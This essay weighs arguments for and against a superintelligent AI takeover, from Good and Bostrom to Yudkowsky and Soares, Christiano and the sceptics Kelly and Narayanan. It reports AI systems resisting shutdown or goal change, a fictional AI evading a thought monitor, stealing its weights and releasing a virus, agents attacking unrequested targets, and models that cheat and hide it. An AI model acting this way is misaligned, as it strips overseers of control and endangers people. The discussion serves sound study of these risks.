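# Would a superintelligent AI take over the world, or would cost, limits and human control prevent it?

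## What the dispute is about

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future against human wishes. Those who think it likely expect AI systems to improve themselves until they are far more capable than humanity, and then to take control of the world. Their opponents reply that extra intelligence helps less than the first group assumes, that people will not let such systems act without restrictions, and that building them is very expensive. Many researchers hold views between these two.

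The two sides agree on more than the tone of their argument suggests. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims: that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI; that the resulting feedback will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans; and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim combines a direction of change with its speed and scale. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, thinks their best arguments count only against the speed and scale. None of these claims is about takeover, so a person could accept all three and still expect humans to stay in charge. The argument for takeover also depends on premises about what such a system could do to people who resist it, how much people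 would let it do, and what it would want.

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify, because it can only play chess. *Takeover*, as defined above, need not kill anyone, and it does not include a dictator seizing power with an obedient AI, because a human is then in control. *Autonomy* is the range of actions an AI can take without a person approving each one. People can grant it, as a company does when it lets a program send emails without anyone checking them first, or an AI can take it without permission, for instance by breaking out of a sealed test environment. *Returns to intelligence* means how much results on a task improve as the person or AI doing it becomes more intelligent. Intelligence beyond a bright child's doesn't improve results at noughts and crosses, because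 the child already never loses, but nobody has found such a limit in mathematics.

### Three meanings of "godlike"

People on both sides sometimes describe a superintelligence as godlike, and the word runs together three very different levels of ability.

The most modest standard is to be better than any one person. Some developers already claim that their models meet it in particular fields. Noam Brown of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in November 2026 that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi quotes Brown and found that the same model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. A superintelligence would have to be far better than the best people in nearly every field.

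A much higher level is to be better than humanity's combined effort. No single person could make a modern computer chip starting from sand, but thousands of firms manage it together. An AI could outdo each engineer in those firms and still fall short of the industry as a whole. Unlike people, though, software can be copied, and with enough hardware, many copies of one system could work at once. An AI that beats each individual might therefore come close to beating everyone combined. How close depends on what the copies cost to run and how much of the work is thinking rather than waiting for experiments and machinery.

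The most capable AI possible would be limited only by physics, and better thinking could not improve it. Even this AI could not send a signal faster than light or compute without energy.

A system that tries to take control has to beat only the opposition it actually meets, which might be much weaker than humanity's combined effort, since humanity has seldom put its combined effort into anything. The opposition would consist of people who notice in time, agree about what they are seeing and have the means to act. Other people might help the system, for money or because it has persuaded them. Small groups of people with ordinary intelligence have seized countries in coups by moving fast while everyone else waited to see who would win. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) includes a similar possibility in her outline of the case she goes on to criticise. In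 that outline, disaster could come from exceptional heights of intelligence or from "highly destructive ideas being available to minds only mildly beyond our own". She also describes a slow version, in which AI systems gradually gather power and resources because they are better at getting them than people are.

The comparison with coups is limited because plotters take over only one country, inherit an army and ministries whose staff follow orders, and may lose power ten years later. Takeover as defined here is worldwide and permanent, so it demands more, though nobody knows how much more. Still, proving that intelligence has a limit would settle little if that limit were far above human ability. The main disagreement is over how large an advantage an AI could gain over partly organised human opponents, and whether that advantage would be enough for it to take over.

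### The takeover claim as a chain

Grace's outline of the argument assumes that superhuman AI systems already exist. The argument is then that any given system is likely to pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and that a set of such systems could take control of the future from humans. Much of the present dispute is about two earlier steps, whether anyone will build such a system and how fast it will improve, which bring the total to five.

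| Link | What has to happen | Sceptical argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Someone builds a superintelligence | Cost |
| Improvement | It improves quickly | Cost; returns to intelligence |
| Power | Its intelligence turns into power over people and resources | Returns to intelligence |
| Room to act | People give it wide autonomy, or it takes autonomy without permission | Autonomy |
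| Motive | It has a reason to take control | None of these three |

The fast version of the story relies on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The idea dates from the 1960s and has gained fresh attention from an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. As Luisa Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now improves its AI about twice as fast as it did a year ago. Sceptics apply the argument from returns here, replying that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so a cleverer researcher may only keep the pace steady. They make a similar point about power, arguing that wars and markets also depend on factories, allies, secret information and luck, which better planning does not automatically provide.

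Cost could prevent developers from building a superintelligent AI or slow an AI's efforts to improve itself. Training and running AI models takes computing power, or *compute*, which requires chips, electricity and money. If each generation of models costs several times as much as the one before, developers may run out of money before anyone reaches superintelligence. Even if they don't, a self-improving system may have to wait years for the next data centre. The argument from autonomy applies at a later stage. According to this argument, even if a very capable system exists, people will keep approving its important actions, as they do with capable employees.

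Whether a superintelligent AI would try to take over is a separate question from whether it could. The usual argument that it would try is that more power makes almost any goal easier to reach. Someone who rejects that argument can reject the prediction of a takeover without disputing any claim about cost or capability.

A sceptic needs only one of these arguments to succeed completely, because the case for a takeover requires every step to hold. But if Williams is right that the best of them count only against speed and scale, most will succeed only in part, by weakening a step or delaying it. The question is then how several weakened steps combine.

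### Multiplying the links

Suppose someone gives the links the following invented probabilities, each on the assumption that all the earlier links hold: 80 per cent for building, 60 for fast improvement, 50 for power, 70 for room to act and 40 for motive. The chance that all five hold is the product:

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 ≈ 0.067

Four of the five steps looked at least as likely as not, but the probability that all five hold is about 7 per cent. This is a good reason to distrust a long argument even when every step sounds plausible.

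The sum is correct only if each probability really does assume that the earlier links hold. People tend to judge each link by itself, and the links share causes. Imagine that the world is one of two kinds and that both are equally probable. In one kind, returns to intelligence are high and every link has a 90 per cent chance, independently of the rest. In the other, returns are low and every link has a 10 per cent chance. Someone who does not know which world they live in will rightly give each link 50 per cent. If they then multiply, they get 0.5⁵, about 3 per cent. The right answer is

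½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295

or nearly 30 per cent, more than nine times as much. Almost all of it comes from the world in which returns are high, where one fact lifts all the links together.

Dependence between the links can also lower the total. Owners alarmed by a system's abilities may lock it down, so greater strength at the power link can leave the system with less freedom to act.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Grace describes a slow version that doesn't require fast improvement. In the first example, the probability that someone builds the system and it improves slowly is 0.8 × 0.4. Such a system might have, say, a 30 per cent chance of turning its intelligence into power, an 80 per cent chance of having room to act, because people have had years to get used to it, and the same 40 per cent chance of having the motive. This route would then add 0.8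 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 3 per cent, raising the total from 7 to 10 per cent. The risk also accumulates over time. A risk of 1 per cent a year, if it is independent from year to year, comes to about 40 per cent over fifty years.

The result also depends on how someone divides the argument into steps. If they split a step rated 80 per cent likely into two and give each half a cautious 80 per cent, the combined probability falls to 64 per cent without any new evidence. Someone who prefers a high figure can get one by thinking up more routes to the same outcome.

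### How capable AI is in late 2026

How probable the building link looks depends partly on what AI can already do, and two measures come up again and again. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they need. It then runs each model on the tasks, six times per task, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

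p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the 50 per cent horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and does not measure how long the model can work alone. AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or code) usually finish several times faster than the person would. The second measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many standard tests into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150.

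AI models have nearly outgrown METR's test, which measures the length of the tasks they can complete. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Timothy B. Lee, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). At 80 per cent success, the same model manages only about 70 minutes (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. Its November 2026 update introduces far longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities still grow exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue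 on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. On the Epoch index, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scores 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 (Jaeho Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

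The growth rate in METR's trend is better established than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time, which Williams puts at three to four months since 2024, changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

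METR's main suite also consists of tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does far worse in actual research work and that the gap between the charts and that work grows every month. His first claim has some support. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour ones without help, well short of what a 12-hour horizon would suggest. But the figures for March were 23 and 13 per cent, so the success rate on this messier work at least doubled in seven months.

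## The case that a superintelligence would take control

The idea that AI could design better AI long predates any AI able to do research. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, set it out in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

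Good favoured building a superintelligent machine. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on having one soon, although James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good later suspected the word "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

A machine better than every engineer could plausibly improve its own design, but Good's reasoning doesn't establish how large the improvements would be. If the first redesign adds ten points to some measure of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the machine never gains more than twenty points. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* gives the popular version, in which AI becomes godlike almost immediately after passing a threshold. For that to happen, each improvement must speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down, and economists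 have built growth models to find out whether it would. In present-day versions of the argument, an AI that was good only at AI research might be enough to start the explosion, whereas Good's machine surpasses everybody at everything before it begins.

### What the advantage would consist of

In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, turned Good's idea into an argument about who ends up in control. He described three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective superintelligence* is a large number of lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform anything that exists today across many general fields. A *quality superintelligence*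 thinks at least as fast as a person and much better. The gap between it and people would be roughly like the gap between people and chimpanzees, which could not design a suspension bridge however many of them tried or however long they had.

Quality superintelligence is the hardest of these forms to picture, because nobody can describe a thought too clever for people to have. The case for takeover doesn't depend on it, because an AI could have an advantage in speed or numbers without being a new kind of mind. Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually build the others, since a fast or well-organised mind could use its extra working time to design a better one.

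A superintelligence with several equals might have to bargain with them. Bostrom therefore asked when one system could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. He compared the front-runner's lead over the next developer with the time an AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If rivals are six months behind and the transition takes a week, the front-runner's AI completes it before any other AI begins. If it takes twenty years, several systems will be making the transition at the same time and none is likely to dominate. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying in November 2026 that America's leading AI companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, an AI would have to make the transition in weeks or a few months for its developer's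 lead to produce a decisive strategic advantage.

Even a large lead has not always resulted in domination. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not take over the world. Bostrom argues that human groups hold back for reasons an AI might not share: they fear failure, they care about things other than domination, and their leaders have to keep members in agreement.

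In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI, improves itself, prepares in secret and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. He calls the sudden change of behaviour a *treacherous turn*. An AI that would lose a fight now has good reason to behave well, whatever it wants, so its owners can learn little from its good behaviour in tests about what it will do once it is stronger. This reasoning applies only to an AI that understands its situation and can plan that far ahead. Less capable systems may show their faults before they learn to hide them, giving developers a chance to notice. Bostrom worried that developers would then correct the visible faults and grow confident just as the systems became able to conceal the rest.

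### Why most goals favour gaining power

None of this explains why an AI would have a reason to take control. Bostrom's explanation rests on two claims, the second of which is close to one that Stephen Omohundro had made in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A chess program doesn't start to care about its opponent's feelings as it gets better at chess, and an AI could likewise be brilliant at science while pursuing a goal that people find worthless. Bostrom's well-known example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

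His second claim, *instrumental convergence*, is that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. Take an AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to acquire them and the electricity to run them. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then calculate none. It should resist anyone who tries to change its goal too, because an AI that no longer cares about pi will stop calculating it. People own the electricity and can switch the AI off, so it has a reason to take control from them, even if it doesn't hate them or want power for its own sake.

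Bostrom argued that even an AI with a modest goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, could keep gathering resources to check its count, because it might never be completely certain that the count was right. This is right about an AI that tries to maximise its chance of success. An AI that stops when it is 95 per cent sure has no reason to keep checking, although Bostrom doubted that developers could rely on building one.

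An AI also wouldn't necessarily take control just because doing so would help it achieve its goals. Robbing a bank would help most people with most of their goals, but very few try it, because they have scruples and would probably get caught. Someone without scruples would be held back only by the chance of getting caught. The argument is therefore stronger the more an AI can expect to succeed, which is why the argument's supporters worry much more about future systems than present ones.

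In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that the bad goals would arise because engineers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that a training program adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do in a new situation. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, yet people crave ice cream and use contraception. Training an AI to be helpful could similarly leave it with aims that coincide with helpfulness only while it is weak. Kraus points out that the comparison is imperfect, because engineers can pause training, run tests and change course, which nobody could do with evolution.

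### The takeover story of Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's. They do not claim that every possible superintelligence would kill people, and they say little about when one might be built. They are confident that a superintelligence would defeat humanity because it could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use technology that nobody has discovered yet. They compare humanity's position to that of a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

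A parable in the book, which the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes in its review, answers the objection that nobody can think their way to power. A group of gods are competing to see whose species will dominate, and one of them backs the early humans. The others protest that these apes have no claws or armour, and that no amount of thought will make their bodies produce rocket fuel. The apes reach the Moon anyway, because thinking let them build what their bodies could not make. (It also took them, by the parable's own count, two million years.)

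Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger with a story about an AI called Sable, presented as one possibility among many. A company named DeepAI finds a technique that makes Sable much smarter when it runs on more chips at once, and uses all its chips to run Sable on hard mathematics. DeepAI has forbidden Sable to think about improving itself, and a smaller AI monitors its thoughts. During the run, Sable starts thinking in terms that the smaller AI can't interpret, and in those terms it decides to improve itself and escape. It can't escape directly, so it arranges for its new aims to survive in the weaker version that DeepAI later sells to the public.

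Copies of that version find one another online. They steal the numbers that make up the model, take cryptocurrency and rent computers on which a large Sable can run unmonitored. Sable then gathers money, laboratories, robot factories and human helpers, some of whom believe it is their boyfriend. It also sabotages DeepAI's competitors. It does not yet kill anyone, because it still needs people to keep the power stations and data centres running. It also does not make itself as intelligent as it can, because it doesn't know how to ensure that a smarter successor would share its goals.

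Instead it releases a virus that causes a mild cold and, a month later, several kinds of cancer. Humanity responds by giving Sable enormous amounts of compute to search for cures and by putting AI into every job the sick have left. The virus keeps mutating, so people remain dependent on AI. Sable eventually works out how to control its successor's goals and becomes a true superintelligence. Once it has enough robots, or invents small enough machines, to manage without people, it kills them, or they die as its industry heats the planet.

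The story answers the common objection that an AI in a data centre has no hands and people control everything it needs. Sable does depend on people for most of the plot, but it gets what it needs by stealing it, buying it or creating an emergency in which people hand it over.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Every stage of the story is open to doubt, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this matters less than it seems to. Someone who plays Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human, can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. If they could foresee the moves, they could play as well as Stockfish does. Similarly, a person might have good reason to predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, even with no idea how it would do so. Yudkowsky made the same point in the 2008 blog post *Belief in Intelligence*, with Garry Kasparov as the stronger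 player.

The formula that chess organisations use for ratings works like this. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An Elo lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The calculation uses no information about moves. So it can be logical to forecast the winner confidently without saying how it would win, and finding a hole in the Sable story doesn't refute the claim that a superintelligence would win.

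However, ratings depend on a record of results. Stockfish has played an immense number of games, but there is no record of contests between a superintelligence and humanity. Applying the chess forecast to such a contest assumes that it resembles chess in the ways that make ratings reliable, and it may differ in at least three of them.

Chess is a closed game in which the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and better calculation leads directly to better moves. Defeating an army or designing a virus also requires facts that calculation can't provide, so anyone attempting either must run experiments, wait for results and cope with bad luck. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an open world helps the cleverer side, which can find moves its opponent doesn't know are possible, as in the example of the cavalry regiment. These points can both be true, since an open world allows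 more surprising plans but makes each one less certain to work at the first attempt.

Chess players also start with equal pieces, while an AI would start with almost nothing against people who own the factories, the weapons and the electricity supply. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a decent amateur. The chess comparison therefore can't show that an AI would win without estimates of how much more skilled it would be and how large a handicap that skill could overcome. Sable deals with the handicap by acquiring its opponents' resources, whereas a chess player can't use the pieces they capture.

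Finally, we know what Stockfish is trying to do because its programmers built it to win at chess, where one player's win is always the other's loss. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of behaviour "wanting", without meaning that the program has feelings. But a forecast that the AI will beat humanity assumes that its goals conflict with humanity's, and only the argument about goals can establish that.

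### What reviewers found missing

The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten, who takes the risk of takeover seriously, objects most to the technique that makes Sable abruptly smarter. He knows of no technique like it, and it turns a world of many competing, slowly improving AIs into one where a single system goes from safe to dangerous during one experiment. He argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a jump is likely, it is their main disagreement with other people who worry about AI, and they should have defended it at length. They spend most of the book arguing that an AI's goals will go wrong, which he suspects is not the step that most readers doubt.

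Kraus argues that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give a superintelligence the right goals, whether one with the wrong goals would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds it. He also sees no clear reason to assume, as the book does, a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI strong enough to take over. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI whose failures people can survive operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. They say that engineers who have tested a spacecraft only on Earth should not be confident that it will work on Mars.

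This reply is stronger than Kraus allows, because it holds even if AI improves smoothly. There will still be a first system that could succeed if it tried, and nobody will have seen an equally capable one try and fail. But if progress is smooth, that system will differ only slightly from the last harmless one, so most of what developers learned from the earlier system should still apply. A jump in ability like Sable's would remove that reassurance. The book's confidence depends heavily on such a jump, though its worry does not.

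Kraus also lists obstacles that Sable overcomes only because people in the story are careless. The plot would have ended early if the company had stopped when its AI began to think in an unreadable language, and it might have ended early if the company or the biology laboratories had had better security. By the time a superintelligence exists, there could also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of them watching for threats. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody will know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might cooperate with one another and exclude people. Kraus replies that the agents' goals would not have to be perfect to prevent cooperation on that scale.

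AI agents have already cooperated without supervision. In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, a large group of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. But these agents all came from one company, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether agents from rival developers, with different training and owners, would side with each other against people.

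The most doubtful part of the story may be how little anyone notices. Nobody tests Sable properly, governments have no meaningful AI laws, and nobody suspects an AI during years of plague. Kraus finds this implausible even for 2025. The online supplement's answer is that humanity isn't great at responding to shocks, a claim Kraus thinks would need its own book to assess. Events since then suggest he is right that people would notice, but it is still unclear whether they would do enough. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that in September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI is still building more capable models.

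### Who in the industry voices the worry

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that with Claude's help he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof has passed several computer checks, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, and independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid. Sable can solve the same problem when the story begins.

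Two days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded with a long statement on X that began "Superintelligence is arriving". In the passages that *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reproduces, Wang claims that a lack of intelligence no longer keeps models from greatly surpassing humanity in every field, but that they still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He reasons that AI research demands less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will be able to automate all of it and will be superhuman at improving themselves. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as concluding that he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

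Wang worries about speed and the gap in ability, which doesn't require an AI to have hostile goals. He objects to a "handover" of society to AI, in which people give control away instead of losing it against their wishes. A day later he wrote that "this path is not inevitable", in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

Wang's reasoning is weakest where he moves from mathematics to every other field. Mathematicians can check a proof at their desks, but much of biology and weapons research has to wait for experiments, and Wang lists experimentation among the remaining gaps. He treats those gaps as small, whereas a sceptic would say they make up most of the work. In a Common Dreams article, the statistician Will Fithian broadly agrees with Wang's statement but notes that Wang never says that Meta will slow down or that governments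 should make it do so. Elon Musk went further than Wang the same day, and Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* quotes him as saying that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", but one extraordinary proof is far from superiority at nearly every intellectual task.

OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, instead argued on 30 November that even a "perfectly aligned" AI, meaning one that aims at what people intend, may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They propose limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, which could loosen as safety methods improve. They would rather never build one than surrender control of the future. An aligned AI would not take over against people's wishes, so the danger must be that people could no longer check whether it is aligned, or correct it if they had made a mistake. In a post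 covered by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these advances could outpace the means of monitoring AI.

Amodei wrote in September that AI's growing ability to build its successors could, if left unchecked, "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He fears that a more capable version of the group that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. But he rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says people can build AI safely, and he opposes a halt but asks for a slower pace.

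These executives have mixed incentives. Calling a product nearly superintelligent advertises it, and shared limits would bind competitors. But those limits would also restrict what the executives' own companies can sell, and Amodei says Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Paul Christiano comes closest to a full takeover argument. He heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he expects AI to automate AI research and soon produce billions of agents that outperform the best people at almost everything. He thinks there would be about a 50% chance of a takeover if developers built such systems as fast as they could. He bases his account of AI's motives less on evolution than on how current models behave. Training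 rewards high scores, and models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly.

Christiano's argument also does not depend on a dramatic escape like Sable's. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports his view that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that leave people very little chance of controlling it. He argues that the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Because the agents lacked that motive, the incident supports his claims about ability and coordination better than his claim that such systems would try to take control.

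## The case that AI will stay expensive, bounded and supervised

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Christiano assume that a large enough advantage in intelligence would give an AI control over people. Sceptics deny that intelligence leads to power so easily. Most still expect AI to be extremely useful, and some expect it to change the world as much as electricity did.

### Kelly's five assumptions

In 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his blog, The Technium. He identifies five assumptions behind the takeover story, argues that no evidence supports them, and offers an alternative to each.

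| Assumption behind the takeover story | Kelly's alternative |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
| People will build a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs won't be either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials |
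| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly argues that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by cleverness, and a squirrel remembers for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He expects AI systems to be similarly uneven in their abilities. This is a fair objection to drawing intelligence as one rising line, but people have power over squirrels despite lacking their memory for acorns. An AI could likewise take over by being better than people only at the activities that win power, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.

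Developments since 2017 count against Kelly's claim that a general system can't outperform specialised ones, since a single language model now translates, writes software and helps to prove theorems. He also found no evidence that AI's abilities were doubling at regular intervals, whereas METR's time horizon now doubles every few months. But Ray Kurzweil, a well-known believer in exponential progress, told Kelly that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so ability itself rises only one level at a time. The Epoch index, which rises by a steady 14 points a year, fits that description rather well, so whether AI is "exploding" depends partly on the scale used.

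Kelly's argument from cost applies only to machines that think like people. In theory, any computer can carry out any computation, given unlimited memory and time. Real computers have neither, so he reasons that a machine could think like a person at a person's speed only if engineers made it from something close to brain tissue. He argues that growing this tissue would be so expensive that it would make more sense to have a baby. But an AI could take over without thinking like a person, and Kelly expects silicon minds to be very unlike human ones.

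Kelly's most durable argument is against *thinkism*, his term for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living cells take days or years, however clever the experimenter. A simulation can run faster than reality, but only because it leaves something out, and someone then has to check whether the omission mattered. Kelly thinks inventing a better mind would also take experiments and failures, which would slow recursive self-improvement.

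Kelly's argument against thinkism is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would cure cancer in an afternoon, but a weaker reason to doubt a takeover, because stealing money and persuading people don't require scientific discoveries. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science considerably and that the chance of a runaway superintelligence is above zero. He compares that risk to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but shouldn't govern everything else people do.

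### Whether anyone knows how to build one

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody has any idea how to create a superintelligence or knows whether one is possible. If one is, he thinks it is many innovations away and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. Developers reply that their models will work out the rest by improving themselves. Newport calls this a "warmed-over" version of an idea from the 1960s and says it lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with the technical details.

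Newport is right that nobody could write down a design for a superintelligence, but this is weak evidence that one is far away, because training can produce abilities that engineers don't know how to program. Language models translate and write software, for example, though nobody could have written down the rules for how they do it. Newport also doesn't specify which innovations are missing, which makes it hard to tell what would prove him wrong.

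Newport doesn't think this makes the companies harmless. In his account, the attack on Hugging Face happened because OpenAI took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many copies into poorly contained environments, all to do well on a hacking test. If the companies carry on as they are, he expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind rather than a catastrophe.

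### Power from tools, knowledge and other people

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out the most developed version of the sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades while people stayed in charge. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, an incoherent idea, but the future they describe still has far more advanced AI than today's. They present that future as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

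They believe that people owe their power much more to tools and knowledge than to their brains, which have hardly changed since the Stone Age. Grace illustrates this with Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American who can get drinks from across the oceans. Bob lives better because other people developed, shared and accumulated ideas, and because banks and the internet let strangers cooperate. An AI slightly cleverer than any one person would therefore be no match for a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a scientist of legendary intelligence, joined it.

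Grace then weakens her own argument. AI systems can read much of what humanity has written, and she guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing it and at coordinating with one another, so they might acquire most of what made Bob powerful. Her argument is also stronger for a small number of AIs than for a hundred thousand copies working together.

If tools are the deciding factor, the fair comparison is between an AI and people who have AI tools of their own. Grace notes that an independent AI artist would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015 but hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use an image generator. In slides for his talk on the essay, Narayanan separates tasks by what limits human performance. He thinks most tasks are unlike chess, where people lose to computers because they can't calculate fast enough. In writing, the limits are intrinsic to the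 task, and in medical research they come from missing knowledge.

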